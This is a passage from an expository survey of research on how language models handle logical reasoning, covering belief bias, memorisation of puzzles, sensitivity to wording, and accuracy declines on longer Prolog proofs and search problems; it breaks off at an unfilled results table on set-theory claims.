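Writing out its steps in a chain of thought should help a model stick to the premises. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 81 problems from FOLIO, the hand-written test of first-order reasoning. One researcher rewrote the premises to violate common sense, and another checked the result. In the prompt, the team instructed the models not to use common sense or world knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy for three of the four models tested.

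| Model | Immediate answer, original | Immediate answer, altered | With steps, original | With steps, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.8 | 74.1 | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 | 43.2 | 65.4 | 42.0 |

When it wrote out its steps, GPT-4 got 80 of the 81 original problems right and 67 of the altered ones. Simply overlooking the changes doesn't explain the drop, since GPT-4 answered correctly 97.4% of the time when Wu and colleagues showed it an original premise next to the altered one and asked which was true in the problem.

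The selection of the 81 problems makes the drop look larger than it should. The set contains every problem for which GPT-4 rated all the premises true and its own rating of the conclusion already matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have scored close to 100% on the originals without reading the premises. Its 82.7% on the altered problems is the better measure of its logic, because its prior rating of the conclusion could no longer supply the answer. That is a respectable score for a 2023 model, but a theorem prover would have scored 100% on both versions.

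An analysis of 1,204 FOLIO problems in their original wording avoids this selection. All four models were right more often when they believed more of the premises, and when their opinion of the conclusion agreed with the correct answer. So their beliefs also affected their answers on ordinary problems that weren't designed to mislead them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

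### A score for memorisation

Unlike knowledge of the world, a memorised solution is useful for only one problem. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a model depends on memorised solutions, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, but then Ana's statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ana, who said so, is a knight. The puzzle can be written as the formula (A ↔ ¬B) ∧ (B ↔ (A ∧ B)), where A means "Ana is a knight", B means "Ben is a knight" and ↔ means "exactly when". The formula has no quantifiers, so these puzzles belong to propositional logic, like the problems about Alice that BERT learned.

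A small change can reverse the solution. If Ben says "At least one of us is a knave", he cannot be a knave, since the statement would then be true. Ben is now the knight and Ana is the knave. The method is the same, so a model that solved the original by reasoning should usually solve the new version, but a model that had memorised "Ana is a knight" will get it wrong.

Xie and colleagues calculate a memorisation score by multiplying a model's accuracy on a set of puzzles by the share of its solved puzzles that it fails after a small change. If a model solves 160 of 200 puzzles, but only 120 of those 160 after the change, its accuracy is 0.8 and it fails a quarter of the puzzles it had solved. Its score is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, meaning that 40 of the 200 puzzles look memorised. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

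Careless errors can also raise the score of a model that has memorised nothing. Suppose a model has a sound method but slips at random on one puzzle in five. It will solve a puzzle and then fail the changed version 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, so its score will be 0.16. Random slips of this kind cannot produce a score above 0.25, the value for a model that is right half the time, so only higher scores are clear evidence of memorisation.

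Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people, and found higher memorisation scores. The score reached about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles used for training. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not trained on, as expected if they had memorised the training puzzles.

Yet fine-tuning also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on every other size. The memorisation score rose during training because the models were solving more puzzles, but the share of solved puzzles that they got wrong after a change fell. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without any worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, whereas guessing would solve one in 256. There are about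 10²⁴ such puzzles, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The models still depended on particular words. When Xie and colleagues made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score on its training puzzles rose to about 0.8. The only extra step the logic needs is to exchange the two labels at the end. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. If so, this is another case of belief bias, which the fine-tuning probably strengthened.

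### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

The training data of frontier models probably includes many copies of the best-known puzzles on the internet. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few characters in each of 97 such puzzles to make the answer obvious.

One famous puzzle is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour, and they cannot. Dividing the counts by 3 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Every meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, which changes all three remainders in the same way, so they always stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.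 In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons, and the answer changes to yes because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

All ten models did much better on the hard original puzzles than on the trivial altered versions. GPT-4o solved 75% of the originals and 20% of the altered versions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% and 74%. Many of the wrong answers were solutions to the original puzzle. In 38 of its 97 answers to the altered versions, o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, used assumptions or steps from the originals. Of those 38, 22 were wrong answers that repeated the original solution almost exactly. Even when o1 answered the chameleon puzzle correctly, it worked through the remainders and concluded that they no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, instead of simply pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

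To check whether the models could solve the easy problems when they were worded differently, Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash retell 64 of them in a new setting, then checked and edited the retellings. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a fan of a different team. The table shows percentage accuracy on the three versions of these 64 problems for six of the nine models tested.

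| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model scored higher on the retold version, by between 5 and 19 points, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. There were probably other causes, since o1 lost 27 points when the puzzles became trivial and regained only 9 when they were retold. It may have kept trying to solve a difficulty that had been removed. A model might also treat an altered number as a typo and answer the question the user seemed to mean. Many of these puzzles need arithmetic as well as logic, so the results are stronger evidence that familiar problems can mislead models than they are about first-order reasoning in particular. On these 64 problems,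 o3 lost no points on the trivial versions, which suggests that models can avoid being misled in this way.

### One order, two descriptions

The altered puzzles have a new answer, whereas a stricter comparison changes only the description. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with people standing in a line. A program puts *n* names in random order and describes the line in *n* − 1 shuffled sentences about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. For the second version, the program rewords some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them all again.

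The two versions are equivalent in first-order logic only with an unstated premise that any English speaker knows, ∀x∀y(Front(x, y) ↔ Behind(y, x)). The answer also depends on a second such premise, that if x is in front of y and y is in front of z, then x is in front of z.

Jiang and Zhai sort the pairs into three groups: both answers right, both wrong, and exactly one right. Average accuracy is the share with both right plus half the share with one right. GPT-4.1, which had to answer just "yes" or "no" without writing any steps, was right on both versions 97.0% of the time with four names. With 1,024 names, the results were:

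- 77.5% right on the original version and 68.5% on the reworded one
- 56.8% of pairs with both answers right
- 32.7% with exactly one right
- about 10.5% with both wrong

If the two answers had been statistically independent, GPT-4.1 would have gotten both right about 53% of the time (0.775 × 0.685), slightly below the actual 56.8%. Its mistakes at this length depended much more on how the text described the underlying order than on the order itself.

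Random variation explains only part of this. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when it received an identical prompt twice, and 87.9% of the time when the second prompt was the reworded version. Shuffling the sentences alone had little effect, but rewording all of them while keeping their order lowered agreement to 80.2%. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it said "yes" 78% of the time although half the correct answers were "no". Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change, so neither vocabulary is harder for both models.

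Jiang and Zhai point out that the question has a shortcut, even with a thousand names. The two people it asks about stand at the ends of the line, so each of them appears in only one sentence. If Amy's sentence puts her in front of someone, she is first, and a model can answer without following the chain. The number of names therefore measures how much text a model has to search, and GPT-4.1's decline does not establish how many steps of inference it can manage. The model may have had trouble finding the right sentence or handling "behind".

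Models find shortcuts in material like this. An earlier version of the program listed the names in the order the people stood. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on that version scored at least 99% with up to 2,048 names. Once the program shuffled the list, the same model scored 62% on the original wording and 66% on the new wording.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four settings of reasoning effort, in per cent.

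| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 names | Reworded, 4–1,024 names | Same answer, 4–1,024 names | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names | Same answer, 2,048 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

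With up to 1,024 names, medium or high effort almost eliminated the effect of rewording. With 2,048 names, accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original version but 65% on the reworded one. Length may not be the only reason for this drop, because the rewording also differed. In the shorter problems given to GPT-5.4, the reworded sentences all described one end of the line, while in the longest they were scattered along it. Scattering them lowered GPT-5.4's score by about eight points on shorter problems when it answered without reasoning, so it probably does not explain the whole difference. Agreement between the two answers is a poor measure by itself. In the low-effort row, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 82.5% of the longest pairs, but both answers were wrong in about a third of all pairs.

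Jiang and Zhai repeated the comparison with facts and if-then rules about made-up words, the same fragment of logic that RuleTaker used. One version had rules of the form "If a and b, then c", and the other had "c holds whenever a and b hold". Average accuracy on the two wordings differed by less than two points for each of the eight models, but the models got only one version right in 18% to 32% of pairs. GPT-4.1 was right on both versions 90% of the time with 4 rules and 36% of the time with 32. With 32 rules, every model was close to guessing, again answering without written steps. Jiang and Zhai did not test identical prompts, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement was random.

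Some kinds of training can make a model less sensitive to wording, but others don't. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on both versions of problems with other relations until it answered those perfectly, but its accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" hardly moved from its original 56%. Reinforcement learning on a different set of relations raised that accuracy to 81%. The two methods used different data, so their results are not directly comparable. Only 28 of the 600 steps of reinforcement learning changed the model, because in the rest it gave equally good answers on every attempt, which left nothing to reward or penalise. So few corrections are very unlikely to have taught it about order from scratch. More likely, it already had most of the ability and learned to use it with more words.

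### Why nonsense words can make no difference

One result seems to contradict all this. Rabern and colleagues asked models which conclusions follow from a set of premises. The models averaged 83.0% in plain English and 84.4% when nonsense words replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs.

The most likely explanation is that nonsense sentences are neither plausible nor implausible, so "all raths are uffish" cannot bias a model towards a wrong answer as "some students write essays" does. The English sentences in that test, such as one about a human who chased a donkey that chased it, were nearly as neutral. Replacing them with nonsense should therefore change little, even for a model with a strong belief bias. The prompt also let the models reason at any length, whereas Lampinen and colleagues and, in most of their tests, Jiang and Zhai measured immediate answers.

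The effect of nonsense words also depends on which words they replace. In the sentences about raths, "all", "no" and "only" keep their meaning, and the logic depends only on them. In the problems about people in a line, the answer also depends on what the relation means. Jiang and Zhai tried two kinds of invented relation. Qwen3.5-27B did well with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", at 87% accuracy, presumably because "more" and "less" show that the two are opposites and that the relation forms an order. With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", every model they tested did little better than its own tendency to say "yes" or "no" would predict, although the prompt stated that one was the reverse of the other. The models had to answer at once, and an English speaker who had just learned the two words might also need to work out the answer on paper.

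Strange symbols can also cause copying errors. Malek and colleagues generated first-order formulas and asked models to pick the correct negation from four options. The symbols were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. For formulas with up to 4 levels of nesting, the choice of symbols made no clear difference. With up to 12 levels, seven models averaged 66% with letters and 57% with random strings. No model did better with random strings than with letters, though two or three of the differences were negligible, and most settings had only a few dozen problems. Malek and colleagues found that models often shortened the strings to single letters in their working and made mistakes in copying them. Such a mistake can spoil a proof even when the model is able to negate a formula correctly.

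Nonsense words are therefore a good test of whether a model needs familiar vocabulary, but a poor test of whether it can reason from premises that contradict what it learned in training. Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested a reasoning model on such premises. GPT-5.4's results suggest that long chains of thought would help, but they come from a problem about a line of a thousand strangers, which doesn't conflict with anything a model learned in training.

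## Accuracy as proofs grow longer

A longer proof gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even when every step is easy. We should therefore expect a model that applies the rules well but slips occasionally to score lower on longer proofs. We have to examine how fast accuracy falls, and the mistakes themselves, to tell whether anything else is going wrong.

### The compounding-error model

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single mistake invalidates the proof. A proof of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 82% of 20-step proofs but only about 13% of 200-step proofs, even though it is equally good at logic in both cases.

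*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that in 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied this formula to every token (a word or part of a word) that a model writes. On this view, long answers are almost bound to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without error, which is 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 693 steps if *p* is 99.9%. An improvement that hardly shows on a short test can therefore let a model complete proofs ten times as long with the same success rate.

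Accuracy can decline faster or slower than the formula predicts, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026). One reason is that models can correct mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but recovers on 5% of the steps after a mistake, its accuracy levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83%, however long the problem. *Faith and Fate* (2023) derives this expression as an upper limit for models that recover only by luck. A model that checks its work could do better. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when shown the same steps in isolation, so they can often recognize mistakes that they fail to catch in time. Another remedy is to repeat each elementary operation and keep the most common result, as *Long-Horizon State Tracking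 in LLMs* (2026) does in a computation of 196 dependent steps.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that needs no planning. Qwen3-32B, answering without written steps, was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show it. Reasoning also helped when a model had to add up many numbers in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

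Correlated errors also change the shape of the decline in accuracy. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, mostly arithmetic, with 200,000 prompts. The formula *pⁿ* fitted the results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the network's attention build up as the task gets longer and cause a wrong output only when they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy includes a parameter that describes how many ways there are to go wrong. For one value of that parameter, the formula is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a noise rate.

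If both formulas give 50% accuracy at some length, *pⁿ* predicts 71% at half that length and the threshold formula predicts 94%. At twice the length, they predict 25% and 16%. Accuracy under the threshold formula stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so a sudden collapse does not prove that a model has reached a problem it has no method for. The threshold formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all until the prompt prescribed a method. The tasks did not include logical proofs.

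### PROLONG, a test with only one way to go

For proofs, the most direct evidence comes from October 2026. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built a test called PROLONG from facts and if-then rules. They wrote these in Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic, which rules out ambiguous English and leaves a model's beliefs about the world with nothing to work on. One small program has four rules, shown here in logical notation:

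1. ∀x∀y((q(y, x) ∧ s(x)) → p(x, y))
2. ∀x∀y((r(x) ∧ t(y)) → q(x, y))
3. ∀x(u(x) → t(x))
4. ∀x(v(x) → u(x))

The facts are r(o1), r(o2), s(o1) and v(o1), and the question is whether p(o1, o2) follows. Prolog uses backward chaining, which starts from the goal, finds a rule that concludes it, and turns the conditions of that rule into new goals. Rule 1 reduces p(o1, o2) to q(o2, o1) and s(o1), which is a fact. Rule 2 reduces q(o2, o1) to r(o2), another fact, and t(o1). Rule 3 reduces t(o1) to u(o1), and rule 4 reduces u(o1) to v(o1), which is a fact. So p(o1, o2) follows. The longest path goes through four rules, so the depth is 4.

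The generator also works from the goal back to the facts. It invents a rule for the goal with a random number of conditions, usually about two, and repeats this for each condition until it reaches facts. One condition always gets the full remaining depth, while the others get a random depth up to that. The programs contain no negation and no rules that loop back on themselves. Each predicate appears in the conclusion of only one rule, so solving a problem never requires choosing between rules or backtracking. RuleTaker's problems, by comparison, could be solved in several ways. PROLONG removes a difficulty found in Saparov and He's tests, where models often failed because they picked a valid step that led away from the goal.

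Each program comes with two questions, one provable and one not. For the unprovable one, the generator copies the facts with different names and alters one copy so that the proof fails. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, which gives 2,400 questions, and random guessing would score 50%. Median length rises from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, well within the models' context windows. A Prolog interpreter answers even the largest in about half a second.

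Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026, with reasoning effort set to high where possible. All eight were close to perfect on shallow problems, so they could parse the notation. Most approached chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as the best model, GPT-5.5, up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to depth 16 but scored 67% at depth 20.

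### Why depth undercounts the steps

This is a failure on proofs of more than twenty steps, because depth measures only the longest path. Most rules have more than one condition, and each condition needs its own proof. The small example has depth 4 and seven goals. Every predicate is a goal exactly once, so the number of predicates in a program gives the size of the whole proof. The table shows medians.

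| Depth | Rules | Goals to prove | Tokens in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | about 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | about 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | about 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

The difference matters for judging GPT-5.5. A score of 67% on a balanced test means the model found about a third of the proofs, if it called everything else unprovable. If errors were independent, that would be one mistake in about 19 steps when each level of depth counts as a step, but one in about 3,900 when each goal does. The second figure would mean that the model rarely makes mistakes but the task is very long. This estimate is rough, since errors are not independent and a model can skip goals, but it shows that "depth 20" can be a misleading measure of how much reasoning a problem requires.

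For the same reason, depths from different tests are not comparable. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test with properties but no relations, depth and width vary separately between 5 and 20, so a proof of depth 20 there may not be as large as one in PROLONG.

Proof size is a weaker explanation for the errors at depth 10. A proof with 229 goals fits on a few pages, and a patient person could check it by hand. Yet most of the models already answered many of these questions incorrectly.

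### The drift towards "unprovable"

Models that scored near 50% on PROLONG were usually biased toward answering "unprovable" rather than guessing at random. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 gave that answer increasingly often beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave it to the great majority of questions. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable conclusions unprovable. GPT-5.5 showed a milder form of the same bias.

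Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up. The mistakes point to overlooked facts as a further cause. In the summaries of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 typically began the failed proofs correctly, then stated that a necessary fact was missing when it was in the program. Overlooking one fact among thousands is enough to make a provable conclusion seem unprovable, whereas the opposite mistake requires accepting a fact that isn't there or failing to check one. If overlooking is the more common error, models will answer "unprovable" more often as programs grow, even if they aren't giving up.

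The same error can produce right answers by accident. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 conclusions unprovable, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, it said a fact was missing when that fact was provable. Another 15 summaries were vague or incomplete, and 14 gave an answer with no reasoning. Only the 34 are clear successes, but the model may also have reasoned correctly in some of the 29 cases without a usable explanation, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the chain of thought. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 itself to sort the explanations and checked a tenth of them by hand. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full chains of thought are public, did worse. It cited the right missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers.

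Overall accuracy overstates how well the models handle unprovable questions and doesn't show how rarely they complete a long proof. Separate scores for provable and unprovable questions would be more informative.

### Separating depth from the length of the text

In PROLONG, problem depth and text length are almost perfectly correlated (0.97). When Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a regression on the original results for four models, length accounted for nearly all of the decline in accuracy. However, when two measures are so closely correlated, a regression can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

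They therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths in each. In the small example above, asking about u(o1) instead of p(o1, o2) reduces the problem to depth 1 without changing the program. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, first on the original problems and then on these shared programs.

| Depth | Accuracy, original | Median tokens, original | Accuracy, shared programs | Median tokens, shared programs |
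|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

Proof depth and text length both affect accuracy. With the text held at about 2,600 tokens, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. At depth 0, where the only task is to check whether the program states a certain fact, accuracy was nearly 14 points lower with the longer text. In a regression on the new results, the two factors had effects of similar size, with the effect of length somewhat larger.

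One in seven lookups failed, which is surprising for 2026 models. But one of the four models has only 4 billion parameters, and the two Qwen3.5 models sometimes ran out of output tokens on programs of this size, so the average may not reflect how well the strongest models perform. "Length" also means different things in the two versions. Every rule in an original problem belongs to the proof, while most rules in a shared program are irrelevant to a shallow question and act as a distraction. The experiment stops at depth 10, far short of the lengths at which GPT-5.5 began to fail.

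### When there is more than one way to go

Most real proofs require choosing which step to take next. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRD, a test designed around such choices. Each rule in its proof problems has a single condition about one person, so the logic is much simpler than in PROLONG. In one example, Fae is inesam and the goal is to prove that Fae is detmi. The rules are that anyone inesam is appddi, anyone inesam is imuack, anyone appddi is moeodf, and anyone imuack is detmi. The model has to give the next step.

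There are two candidates for the first step, appddi and imuack, and the rules for inesam don't indicate which to choose. Looking one step further shows that imuack leads to detmi. DeepRD measures complexity by this *lookahead*, the number of rounds a search needs to identify the right first step if it explores all branches in parallel. In this example, the lookahead is 2. A single chain of a thousand rules has a lookahead of only 1, because there is only one possible first step. Lookahead captures planning, which PROLONG leaves out almost entirely.

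DeepRD has 2,220 examples, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the start. Each problem is written both in English and as a graph of numbered points and arrows, in which the model must find a whole path. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and did a few runs with the full o3.

On an older graph test, R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, but the average lookahead was below 2. On DeepRD's graphs, accuracy dropped abruptly to zero. For the reasoning models, this happened at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when the graphs had more branches. When the problems were in English and the models had to give only the next step, accuracy dropped at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. It then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the same as guessing.

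The models failed even on single chains once the chains were long enough, but all of them were nearly perfect when the arrows were listed in the order of the path. Finding the next arrow in a shuffled list was evidently a large part of the difficulty. R1's chains of thought confirm this. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked an arrow in the middle of the search 15 times and an arrow leaving the starting point 5 times. It then followed the remaining arrows correctly. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake on PROLONG a year later, on far larger problems.

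To see how much a limit at these lookaheads matters, Rameshkumar and colleagues measured several real datasets. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, 99% of problems have a lookahead of 100 or less, so the models would handle nearly all of them if the graph were small enough to read. Mathematical proofs look harder. In the NaturalProofs collection, the median proof is about 16 lines long, and a quarter have more than 32. The researchers treat lines as equivalent to lookahead, which is a loose comparison. One line may contain many inferences, but a mathematician also knows which methods usually work and so does not search blindly. The models' accuracy at finding an error planted in these proofs fell steeply with length, though the data were noisy enough that models also reported errors in unaltered proofs.

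Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models do not generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training examples. This is plausible, but the researchers could not inspect the training data and inferred its complexity from public datasets. Training can also change the limit, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) studies how far reinforcement learning extends it.

### Whether the models simply ran out of room

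A model may fail at a long proof because it runs out of tokens, since every model has a limit on its output. This objection dominated the argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost nothing beyond a certain size. Just before that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

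Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised several objections:

- At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 discs would not fit into 64,000 tokens, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the study had counted failures on such cases.
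- If a model gets 99.99% of tokens right, it will produce 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time.
- In a few trials, models asked for a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs nearly always wrote a correct one.

The objection about the river puzzle is right. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version, along with the stacks of more than 12 discs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the river puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have far fewer solutions. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

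The output limit does not explain the main result, however. Eight discs need about 2,500 tokens of moves and ten discs about 10,000, and the models were already failing at these sizes. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. But the first wrong move typically came early, at around the 40th of 255 moves with eight discs, and stopping too soon would not cause an illegal move. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight discs. The short program shows that a model can state the method, but this does not settle the matter, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training data probably contains many copies of the solution.

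Researchers still disagree about what kind of failure this is. Shojaee and colleagues found that writing the method into the prompt did not help, and saw this as further evidence of weak reasoning. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that a model that has the plan and still fails has trouble carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) takes the same view. Raju and Netrapalli relabelled the discs at random to prevent recall, supplied a simple rule for each move, and found that accuracy declined along the curve that their theory of accumulating noise predicts. This supports the view that the failures are slips, though a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit for more than one reason. A slip makes a proof wrong just as a misunderstanding does, but it is easier to fix because a second pass or a conventional program can catch it.

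Output limits may also explain PROLONG's results, because Al-Negheimish and colleagues capped most models at 64,000 output tokens and the Qwen models at 82,000. They accept that a higher cap might raise accuracy. It very probably would for the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, which ran out of tokens before answering even at depth 10. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. Rameshkumar and colleagues had found a similar pattern on DeepRD, where R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits and wrote less as the problems became very hard.

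At PROLONG's greatest depths, the token cap may have been tight even for models that stayed below it. Writing out all 5,604 goals of a typical proof at depth 22, at ten tokens each, would take about 56,000 tokens and leave little room for searching or checking. A model that used 20,000 cannot have written out the whole proof, so it must have skipped parts or stopped at what it took for a missing fact. A test with a much higher cap could show whether models would use the extra tokens. At depth 10, the same calculation gives about 2,300 tokens, so the models had more than enough room to write out the proof and check it several times, but the four open-weight models still averaged only 70% accuracy.

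## Accuracy as variables, rules and irrelevant premises are added

In PROLONG, each extra level of depth also adds rules, facts and text. Other tests vary the size of a problem, or how its parts connect, while the proof stays short or grows much more slowly.

### Sets that cannot exist

Ibragimov and colleagues generate claims that certain sets exist. Their claims use three relations: X ∈ Y (X is a member of Y), X ⊆ Y (X is a subset of Y, so every member of X is also a member of Y) and X ⊊ Y (X is a proper subset, so Y also has at least one member that X lacks). Each claim lists several relations that must hold together, as in

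∃X₁∃X₂∃X₃(X₁ ∈ X₂ ∧ X₂ ⊆ X₃ ∧ X₃ ∈ X₁)

The model has to judge whether the claim is true in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard system of axioms for sets. This claim is false. It requires X₁ to be a member of X₂ and every member of X₂ to be a member of X₃, so X₁ would be a member of X₃. But it also requires X₃ to be a member of X₁, and the axiom of regularity forbids two sets from being members of each other. Replacing ∈ with ⊆ throughout makes the claim true, because any three equal sets satisfy it.

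Ibragimov and colleagues prove that a claim of this kind is false exactly when its relations form a cycle that contains at least one ∈ or ⊊. A cycle with ∈ in it leads to a loop of membership, as in the example. A cycle of subsets makes all its sets equal, so none can be a proper subset of the next. If there is no such cycle, the sets can be built one after another, each consisting of all the earlier ones: ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}} and so on. Every set in this series is both a member and a proper subset of every later one, so all the listed relations hold if they point from earlier sets to later ones. (Sets that form a cycle of ⊆ count as one set.)

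The task is therefore to find a cycle in a list of arrows. A false claim may list fourteen relations when only three matter, so the number of relations it lists does not determine the length of its refutation. Extra variables probably add little difficulty by themselves, since a model can ignore a variable that appears in no relation.

In one experiment, the claims had 3 to 15 variables and 2 to 10 relations, all of them ∈. Half were true, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. In a second version, each claim contained one negation. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the 26 model versions tested, averaged over the number of variables.

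| Model | 2 relations | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2, with negation | 10, with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
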